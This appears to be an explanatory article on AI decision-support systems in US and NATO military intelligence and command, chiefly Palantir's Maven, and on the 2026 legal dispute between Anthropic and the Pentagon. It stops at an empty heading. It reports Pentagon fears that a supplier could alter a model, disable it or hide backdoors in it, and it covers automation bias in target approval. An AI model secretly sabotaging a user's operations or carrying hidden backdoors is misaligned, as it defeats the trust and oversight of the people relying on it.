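# Specialised AI models for military intelligence, surveillance and command: design and oversight

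## What military intelligence and command systems do, and where AI enters them

Armed forces collect far more information than their staffs can read, and commanders need some of it within hours or minutes. Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) means collecting information about an adversary or an area and turning it into assessments that commanders can use. Command and control (C2) is how a commander understands a situation, decides what to do, gives orders and tracks their execution. For example, filming a road with a drone is part of ISR, while the headquarters map that shows the road and the order to close it are part of C2.

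AI models now do part of the work of both intelligence and command. They mark vehicles in satellite images, summarise reports, draft plans and work out which aircraft should fly where. Some are general models, large commercial products built for many uses, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. Others are domain-specific models, trained or adapted for one field, here military intelligence or command. How much a domain-specific model adds depends a good deal on which step of the work it is meant to help with.

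Most of these models are part of decision-support systems, software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since 2025). The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pieced together a long public account of the system in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which gives a sense of the problem Maven addresses. In 2022 the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's pictures.

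### One report, from sensor to assessment

In a hypothetical case, a satellite photographs a warehouse yard near a coast and shows eight lorries that were not there last week.

An object detector is a model trained on thousands of labelled pictures to draw a box around each vehicle, ship or aircraft in a new picture and label it with a name and a confidence score. In Maven, the boxes appear in yellow on the user's screen. For the eight trucks in the warehouse yard, the detector would draw eight boxes marked "truck", each with a score. This saves someone from searching the picture by eye, but it does not establish who owns the trucks or what they carry.

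An analyst tries to find that out by comparing the picture with other sources, such as radio intercepts, older imagery, or another agency's report about the same warehouse. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in March 2026 that people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering the data and 3 percent analysing it. By 2024, the Maven installation at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS.

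Much of this material is text, which language models can process. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, and as a result it can answer questions, summarise and draft. Its training text ends at some date and normally contains no secret reports, so on its own it cannot answer reliably about the warehouse. In retrieval, software finds the relevant documents and gives them to the model, which answers from them. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of the work it will do, such as a few thousand raw reports, each paired with an experienced analyst's summary. Fine-tuning might teach a model the abbreviations and the house style, but it would not supply this morning's intelligence. People who propose to "train a model on our intelligence" sometimes confuse teaching a model these conventions with giving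 it current information.

If the analyst concludes that the lorries carry missiles, the site goes into a database as a target record, with a location, a description, the evidence and the date. A good record also includes provenance, meaning where each piece of information came from, when, and who changed it. A language model can draft such an entry from the reports, while a much simpler program can flag entries that nobody has checked for a year. The simpler program may matter more, because records can stay in use after the pictures behind them are out of date. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a preliminary US assessment that the maps behind the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab did not show that the building had long since passed from military to civilian use.

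Planning comes next. Staff officers prepare several courses of action, which are candidate plans for a commander to compare, such as keeping watch on the yard, blocking the road out of it, or attacking it. Language models can write first drafts of these plans. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*) that Maven can go through large libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action.

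Deciding who should carry out a plan suits an optimiser, a program that searches the possible assignments for the one that scores best against a stated goal within stated limits. Even small cases have too many possible assignments to check by hand. Ten surveillance aircraft can cover ten areas, one each, in 3,628,800 ways. Planning in-flight refuelling is also complex, and NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Three ACT Initiatives Turning Innovation into Operational Capability* (2026) lists a dedicated system for it among the tools already in operational use. Maven has an algorithm that proposes and ranks the forces available for a task, and its users can compare them by time, distance and fuel. No optimiser gives weight to anything the staff left out of the goal, so if nobody entered the clinic next to a warehouse, the best-scoring plan takes no account of it.

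Then the commander decides. By this point the eight yellow boxes have become a line such as "missile carriers, high confidence, option B recommended", which may leave out much of the doubt from earlier steps. Suppose the detector and the analyst's identification are each right nine times in ten, and the record is up to date nineteen times in twenty. If those errors are independent, all three are right only about 77 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95). No single step looks alarming, and a commander who reads only the last line cannot see the combined chance of error.

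After the order is carried out, sensors collect new data and someone assesses the result. Detectors can compare images from before and after, and language models can read the written damage reports. Klare describes Maven, with Claude built in, reviewing such reports and producing new target lists within minutes. The assessment therefore also serves as the first report of the next round, and any mistake in it carries over.

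Headquarters automate some of these tasks more than others. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a London defence institute, lists seven groups of tasks in the targeting cycle for which Maven has tools. They range from fusing data to estimating collateral damage and assessing a strike afterwards. The commentary notes that many of the tools use AI and that the degree of automation differs from one group to the next. So "the military used AI for targeting" can mean almost anything from software drawing a yellow box around an object on a screen to software producing a finished plan.

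### How Maven grew

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 for the narrow purpose of developing software to detect, tag and track objects and people in video and images from aircraft and satellites. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir joined shortly afterwards. Around 2022 the Pentagon split the work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery and maps, produced the detection models, while the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) paid for Maven Smart System licences and managed the system's text functions. The name "Maven" has been confusing since then because it can mean either a government programme that includes the detectors or the Palantir platform that shows their output on a map together with radar, intercepts, documents and the positions of friendly forces.

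What users mostly praise is the single map. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, said in March 2026 that the same work had previously taken eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to another by hand. The money followed. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* puts the first contract, of May 2024, at $480 million over five years, and the ceiling after an increase a year later at nearly $1.3 billion. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors, weapons and decision-makers of all its services.)

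Language models were a late addition to these systems. In November 2024 Palantir and Anthropic announced that Claude would run on classified networks through Palantir's software, and for more than a year Claude supplied Maven's language functions. Then Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over limits on the model's use. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told journalists in September 2026 that all the Maven work had moved off Claude "months ago" and that its users now had ChatGPT and Grok. A month later Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, gave a longer list: models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. People who build an application on the platform choose the model themselves, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s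 Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*.

Sankar said that the change had no operational impact, though he has a product to sell and ease of switching is one of its selling points. Still, a swap that took months rather than years fits the platform's design. Its detectors are domain-specific and trained on military imagery, while its language models have been general ones that Palantir plugs in. Anyone who argues that military work needs specialised models has to say whether they mean the detectors or the language models, because the Pentagon chose specialised models for imagery years ago but has mostly used general ones for text. Stanley's stated policy allows both. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, he says that the department will take commercial models, customise them with its own data, and build its own where it must.

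On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered in a memo that the Maven Smart System become a "program of record" by the end of the fiscal year in September. A program of record is a formally approved programme with its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. Feinberg also moved the mapping agency's duties for the platform to the CDAO. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that the practical effect is on the armed services, which tend not to organise training and maintenance for a system until it has that status. She thought Maven had spread so fast because it had very little structure, and worried that the new status might end that.

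The office that received Maven, the CDAO, has since changed its name. On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it was now the Super Intelligence Office and said that existing programmes would continue without interruption, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The change follows an executive order of 29 September that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The new name marks no technical advance, because the order defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the old one does in law, as Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) points out. More importantly, the office's redesigned website names only its two top officials, and *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent,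 2026) reports that Pentagon spokespeople would not say who now directs the Maven programme.

NATO has its own version, also from Palantir. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025) calls it the alliance's first AI-enabled command and control system for warfighting. On 22 June 2026 it reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability, which means that the software met the requirements of the alliance's operational command, not that every headquarters was using it. The announcement, NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), mentions further installation in subordinate headquarters. NATO says that the platform can take any model and gives France's Mistral and America's Meta as examples, so the choice of models is more European than in the American system.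 About 550 people have used it at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026).

### Maven in the war with Iran

The US air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026 and made Maven famous. Almost every account includes the figures of about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in 38 days, but both are less clear than they seem.

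CSIS writes that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets. These claims differ, because if planners had entered a target in a database years earlier and software only matched it to an aircraft on the day, it would count under the CSIS wording, but it would be hard to say that Claude generated it.

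The larger figure comes from a White House accounting of 8 April, which gave more than 13,000 targets, among them over 2,000 command-and-control sites and 1,500 air defence sites. Stanley has repeated the total. Other sources give a similar figure for strikes instead of targets. Breaking Defense writes of 13,000 airstrikes, and a panellist at the Council on Foreign Relations spoke of over 13,000 strikes "with AI assistance". One target can take several strikes, so the two counts need not match. The White House count also did not measure what Maven contributed in each case. Accounts differ on which model helped. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports a Pentagon statement crediting Grok with a part in 2,000 strikes over 96 hours, while most accounts of the opening days name Claude.

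It is unclear how much of the pace was due to AI. Craig Jones, a lecturer at Newcastle University who studies war, told Fortune (2026) that the opening strikes would have been impossible, or almost impossible, to carry out in that way without it. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Kane and Chaudhry say only that the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which was fought without Maven. If older methods could reach close to half the 2026 pace, the increase over what was possible before Maven cannot have been tenfold.

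The claim may be closer to the truth about staff. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 targeting cell with roughly 20 people, where the original had more than 2,000. Sankar claims a larger gain, saying that planning a day of 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. These figures measure speed or headcount, not whether the targets were the right ones. A first-day strike total also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were ready and how much of the target list planners had prepared in peacetime.

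Usage is easier to establish. The Pentagon told Breaking Defense that activity on Maven's classified side rose 89 percent from one month to the next during the campaign. At one point users went through about 20 billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) in a day. Breaking Defense counts a quarter of a million tokens a day as heavy use for one person, so this equals the daily use of about 80,000 heavy users. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said the number of people with access grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September.

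Many of the newcomers may never look at a target. The war showed that the Pentagon could not easily plan operations against a 90-day picture of its own munitions. By September 2026 Stanley was describing work to bring readiness, supply chains and budgeting into the platform. He told Harper's conference audience that the department was already "really good" at the tactical uses and that his job had shifted towards logistics. A wrong answer about spare parts does less harm than one about a targeted building, and people usually discover it sooner. Logistics is therefore a safer place to learn what these models get wrong, though the Pentagon turned to it only after the tactical uses.

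### Decision support and weapons

Once switched on, a weapon that selects its own target attacks without a further human decision, whereas a decision-support system only makes a recommendation. The distinction is clear in principle, and the people who run these systems insist on it. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude sat "on top" of existing software and had no connection to anything that could launch a weapon. The US Army describes its experiments in similar terms. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) describes exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado, in which the 4th Infantry Division trained models to go through sensor data and nominate targets, and a commander then decided whether to order fire. Sankar flatly denies that AI is picking the targets.

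Even if these statements are all true, they leave open the important question of what the person does between the recommendation and the order.

Part of the difficulty is technical. In May 2026, Palantir representatives told the defence publisher Janes that a customer can automate parts of the platform to the point where an operator approves a target and the software makes the remaining connections from sensor to weapon. In one example, a pilot would only have to confirm by releasing the missile. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports this as the company's description of what the product can do. It is not evidence that any force fights that way, but it does show that the same software can leave more or fewer of these steps to people, depending on its settings. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that a platform for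 sharing a picture of the situation and a platform for command and control are "two fundamentally different things", and that Maven's new status could move it from the first towards the second. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, is also moving towards command and control. Its website lists a project with Indo-Pacific Command to field "initial targeting agents", which are models that carry out a series of steps by themselves, within a year.

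The remaining difficulty is time. Sankar's figure of four hours for 1,000 strikes, if accurate, allows about 14 seconds for each. Nobody can read a target record in that time, let alone question the evidence in it. Careful review may have happened earlier, when analysts put each site on the list, and other officers may check again afterwards. But the person at the planning screen is not the safeguard, so anyone who relies on the claim that "a human decides" has to show where in the process a person had enough time and evidence to reject the target.

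Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that it could turn human approval of AI recommendations into "a mere formality". Several Western militaries ask for "appropriate" or "context-dependent" human involvement, in RUSI's summary, but these rules leave much to judgement. Approval rates alone cannot show whether officers are checking the recommendations. If officers approve 99 in 100, the recommendations may be excellent, or the officers may have stopped looking.

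## Choosing a model and a supplier

The choice of model for a military planning tool determines whether the tool still gives answers when the link to headquarters fails, who can replace the model, and which uses its maker forbids. The Pentagon settled on specialised detectors for imagery years ago. For text, it has three broad options. It can use a general model in a data centre unmodified, give that model access to military documents through retrieval, or adapt a smaller model to military work and run it locally, on a server in a vehicle or even on a laptop.

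A model in a data centre can run on a classified network that is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. But the user still needs a working link to the data centre, and in a war the enemy will try to cut or jam that link.

| | General model in a data centre | General model with military documents attached | Smaller adapted model run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
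| Capability | Best at broad reasoning, but has no secret or recent information | The same, plus current facts if the search finds the right document | Weaker overall, sometimes close on the narrow work it was adapted for |
| Connection | Needs a link to the data centre | Needs a link to the data centre and to the documents | Needs none to give an answer |
| Security | Questions leave the unit, and a large site is a target | One search tool reaches many secrets, so access rules matter more | Questions stay in the unit, but an enemy can capture the device |
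| Cost | Payment by use, little hardware for the unit | Adds the work of collecting and cleaning documents | Hardware and adaptation up front, and adaptation again for each new base model |
| Speed of updating | Waits for the supplier's next model and the buyer's tests | Minutes for a document, as slow as before for the model | Slow, because every device needs the new version |
| Control | Supplier sets the terms and trains the next version | Same, though the buyer keeps the documents | Buyer holds the model itself |

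General models need less military training for ordinary text work than one might expect. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a handbook, a passage from a handbook and a mission report. It did well without military fine-tuning and kept the essential points when asked for other lengths and formats. Three texts and two readers are thin evidence, but Copilot then ran on GPT-4 Turbo, whose training data ended in October 2023, so current models should do at least as well. Johansson and Riihonen also found that repeating the same conversation on another day produced different suggestions for no apparent reason. Their main worry about commercial cloud services was access and operations security (keeping an enemy from learning plans through everyday activity).

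The software around a model can matter more than the model. One US official told Vincent in September 2026 that 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription did the work of four hours on government systems. That is one person's estimate, but the reasons behind it were limits of the platform rather than the models, and a buyer who compared only test scores would miss them. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform for general models, had no API (a connection through which other programs can use a model), no way to build agents and no access to the official's inbox.

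Attaching documents is the easy middle course once somebody has gathered them. In Defense One's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller*, an article from May 2025, Dan Tadross of the data company Scale AI said that when he was a Marine, nobody was collecting the reasons aircraft changed their routes, because that information sat in a chat system. David Wiltse, the chief data and AI officer at European Command, the US headquarters for Europe, said that most of the data his command needed came from elsewhere. A local model needs the same documents, and somebody has to copy them onto each device before the link fails.

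Updating a model also differs from updating ordinary software. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes the process from evidence that the government did not rebut. A Claude model on the Pentagon's systems is static, and Anthropic cannot see users' questions, alter the model or shut it down. To improve it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it in operations. The Pentagon's rule that it should adopt new models within 30 days of release is therefore easier to meet when the model runs in one data centre than when it runs on a thousand laptops.

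General and specialised models overlap more than the table suggests, because the makers of general models also adapt them. Anthropic made a version of Claude for national security users, called Claude Gov, which the Pentagon had used since March 2025. That same year the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude. It refused some of the agency's prompts, presumably because studying dangerous diseases involves questions that a public chatbot should refuse. OpenAI told Defense One that it also builds tools for the government on smaller, more specific datasets, and gave its work on nuclear weapons safety as an example.

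### The sellers' case for specialised models

Most of the public argument for specialised language models comes from people who sell or invest in them. Washington Technology's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* gathers their main claims, all of which are best read as sales arguments, though some are good.

Smack Technologies has raised $32 million to build what it calls a "frontier lab for national security". Its co-founder Andrew Markoff, a former Marine special operator, says there is "no training set for World War Three" and that military manuals do not contain the knowledge a model needs, so experienced people have to supply it. He also says models like Claude cannot do the detailed calculations of time and space that decide which munition must be where, at which second, and in contact with which sensor. Jason Rathje, who leads webAI's public-sector business, says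 armed forces want systems tuned for particular tasks, and that they want "sovereignty", by which he means control over the data, the model and the machines it runs on.

The investor Sherman Williams of AIN Ventures concedes that no startup will beat the large companies on reasoning tests. But he argues that a local model "85% as capable" is better than GPT-5 when nobody can connect to the data centre running it. He adds that data centres are vulnerable even when the connection works, and points to Iran's targeting of an Amazon Web Services site in Bahrain.

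The point about connection holds regardless of who makes it, because a unit that expects jamming needs a model that works without a link, however good distant models become. Markoff's claims are weaker. If there is no training set for a world war, Smack does not have one either. Its product would contain experienced operators' judgement about a war that none of them has fought, which may be valuable but is not data. He may be right that language models are bad at timing and assignment, but those are tasks for an optimiser, and a general language model can pass the figures to one and explain the result.

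Pete Walker of IntelliGenesis, a defence AI firm, complains instead that large models tend to give users the answers they want. His firm is working on a framework that makes a model challenge the user's assumptions. The fault is common to language models, though, and a small model adapted from a general one can inherit it. A supplier's military experience does not remove it.

General models also improve quickly, so an adapted model falls behind unless it is regularly updated. Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent that the lead in the industry changes every month, "maybe every week". He said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Michael was defending his own decision to drop Claude, so his ranking deserves some suspicion. But general models are clearly improving fast, and Williams's comparison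 with GPT-5 was out of date within months.

The sellers have an answer to this. Williams says that the startups adapt open-weight models, which anyone can run and change, rather than trying to train better models than OpenAI. When the open-weight models improve, the startups can start again from a better base. That is fair, as long as somebody pays to repeat the adaptation and testing each time. A buyer needs to compare the adapted model with the newest general model, given the same documents, because beating last year's general model when it had no documents proves very little.

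The US Army is already pursuing specialised models. At about the time of the break with Anthropic, it announced Project Aria, which is meant to develop and deploy new models and tools for "real operational problems". *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that a pilot programme in the Pacific is working out how to get advanced tools to units far from any data centre. Neither project is yet evidence that specialised models do the work better, because Aria's announcement only states what the Army intends, and the pilot is about delivering tools rather than improving their answers.

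### Availability against accuracy

The choice between a weaker local model and a stronger general model that needs a communications link depends on how often the link works and how much harm a mistake would do. A rough calculation can use two published test scores, 86 percent for a local model and 92 percent for a general one.

Suppose a headquarters has 100 questions and the models' scores carry over to its work. The local model is always available and gives 86 right answers. The general model gives 92 if the link always works, and proportionally fewer if it does not. If a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, the local model is the better choice once the general model is reachable less than about 93 percent of the time (86 ÷ 92). With a link that works 90 percent of the time, for example, the general model gives about 83 right answers. Williams has this case in mind, and he is right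 under these assumptions.

Now suppose that a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good. The local model's 86 right answers earn 86 points and its 14 wrong ones lose 140, so it scores minus 54, and the headquarters would do better with no model. With a perfect link, the general model scores 92 minus 80, or plus 12. It scores plus 6 if the link works half the time and zero if the link never works, so the local model is the worse choice however heavy the jamming.

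The result flips because the two models are only six points apart in accuracy but much further apart in errors. The local model makes 14 mistakes per 100 questions and the general one makes 8, so the local model makes 75 percent more. It is worth using only if a mistake does less than about six times as much harm as a right answer does good (86 ÷ 14), while the limit for the general model is 11.5 times (92 ÷ 8). The gap would be larger still if Williams's "85% as capable" means 85 percent as many right answers. His local model would then get about 78 questions in 100 right and make 22 mistakes, nearly three times as many as the general one.

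Progress in general models also moves the first threshold. If the general model reached 96 percent and the local one did not change, the local model would be the better choice only when the link worked less than about 90 percent of the time.

The calculation leaves out a lot. It scores having no model as zero, but without one a tired staff officer answers the question and also makes mistakes. It assumes that every wrong answer does harm, although a person may catch some of them first. A well-calibrated model, one whose stated confidence matches how often it is right, could decline questions it is likely to get wrong, and a local model that did so might be useful even where errors do serious harm. Test questions with agreed answers are also more clear-cut than the questions that come up in a headquarters.

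Perhaps the largest omission is that links do not fail at random, because an enemy jams them during an attack. A link that works 95 percent of the time over a year may therefore be down in the one hour when the staff most need an answer. This strengthens the case for a local model, but a wrong answer is also likely to do the most harm in that hour.

A headquarters can keep both the remote and the local model, and use the local one when the link drops. When mistakes are minor, this works better than either model alone. With the tenfold penalty for mistakes, every question sent to the local model loses points on average, and the staff would do better to wait or work by hand. A local model therefore suits jobs such as looking up a repair procedure, where the user soon notices a wrong answer, but is a poor choice for deciding what a building is.

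### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A buyer can test a model's accuracy and measure a communications link, but will find it harder to know which uses the supplier will refuse to allow. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about such restrictions.

Anthropic's terms for defence users were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contractual, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model. For some time the Pentagon does not seem to have objected to the limits. While they were in place, it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and,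 in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for a term that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two main ones, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Anthropic kept the surveillance restriction partly because it believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for, so a use could be lawful even though lawmakers had never considered it. It also thought that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier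 if it preferred.

The Pentagon thought a supplier should not add limits beyond those in the law. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. Michael's objection was more practical. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to plan around such a call. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operational decisions beyond the usage limits.

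Then came Venezuela. US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, and Claude reportedly played some part in the operation. According to Michael, Anthropic officials afterwards called Palantir to ask whether their models had been involved, which was "a whoa moment for the whole leadership at the Pentagon". (Washington Technology calls the raid Operation Midnight Hammer, but that was the US bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The Venezuelan raid was Operation Absolute Resolve.)

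The meaning of the call is in dispute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested to the appeals court that there had been a misunderstanding, although press reports submitted by the company itself said it had raised concerns with Palantir. The California court could not tell from the government's record whether the executive who asked was worried about Claude's ability, the law or something else. Nothing in the record showed an attempt to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. The episode is weak evidence that Anthropic might sabotage an operation, but better evidence for Michael's other complaint, that the Pentagon depended on one supplier and had no alternative ready.

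On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats seem inconsistent, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. The campaign against Iran began the following day,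 while Claude was still part of Maven.

A supply-chain designation lets the Pentagon exclude a company's products from sensitive systems, including those its contractors build. Michael gave the reasons for designating Anthropic in a four-page memo of 2 March. He wrote that the company could disable or alter the model during operations, that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

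### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March.

The older law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation under that law while the case went on, and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. By then the government had backed away from the claim about backdoors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and that other parts of the government were still discussing how to use Anthropic's newer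 model, Mythos. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports Michael's answer that the company was still a designated risk, which was true under the second law.

That law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader, and challenges to it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the supply of military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Sharon Swingle, for the government, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Kelly Dunbar, for Anthropic, replied that a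 department that does not trust a model can simply decline to buy it, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports.

On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Under the 2018 law the risk can come from "any person", and the majority held that no bad motive is necessary. It disagreed with Lin on free speech, finding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

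The majority also answered the point that Anthropic has no remote switch. It said that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is a sound account of how a buyer comes to depend on a supplier, but it applies to every supplier. Anyone who buys a model instead of training one depends on somebody else's choices about the next version, including a force that runs an open-weight model on its own laptops. Anthropic differed from other suppliers because it had stated its limits and would not drop them.

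Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on roughly those grounds. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it requires deliberate subversion and deceit. A company that openly enforces the restrictions in its contract does not fit that description. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

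Dunbar's suggestion that the Pentagon could simply stop buying would have been hard to carry out, because much of its Claude came inside contractors' products such as Palantir's, and ending one contract with Anthropic would not have removed it. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every use by every contractor. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but that commanders face uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses of a tool that operations depend on. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy elsewhere and to make contractors do the same on military work. It is a much weaker reason for Hegseth's original order, which Lin found he had no authority to give, and which told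 contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic even on business unrelated to the military.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still undecided on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court acts, the designation under the 2018 law stands. The Pentagon has meanwhile stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). A victory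 would therefore not by itself put Claude back into Maven, though it would clear the company's name and reopen the market to it.

### Limits and suppliers after Anthropic

OpenAI made a deal for the Pentagon's classified networks as Anthropic's collapsed. Its contract sets a different kind of limit by allowing only cloud deployment. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, explained that autonomous weapons need a model that runs locally, so one that runs only in a data centre cannot go directly into weapons, sensors or other operational hardware.

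A cloud-only limit is easier to enforce than Anthropic's because it depends on where the model runs, not on what the customer promises, but it covers less. A model in a data centre can still recommend targets over a network, and Palantir has described how a customer could automate most of the steps between an approved target and a weapon. The limit by itself does not restrict surveillance either, since surveillance software can run in a data centre. Amodei, a competitor with an obvious interest, called OpenAI's reported safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

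The cloud-only term also gives the units most likely to lose their connection to the cloud more reason to use a local model, because they cannot rely on OpenAI's model under that contract. If that model is open-weight and runs on their own machines, its maker cannot see what they do with it and has no practical way to stop them.

In May 2026 the Pentagon widened access to its classified networks from one supplier to eight. Michael later told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because that model might have fallen behind the others. Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon if one company refuses a request or falls behind. It also weakens any company that wants to set limits, since the Pentagon can replace it more easily. Hegseth had already told Amodei in February that other vendors had never raised such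 concerns.

People outside the Pentagon can rarely check what those vendors agreed to. The Intercept, a news organisation, had to sue to obtain the records about OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI used in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

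## Adapting a language model to military text

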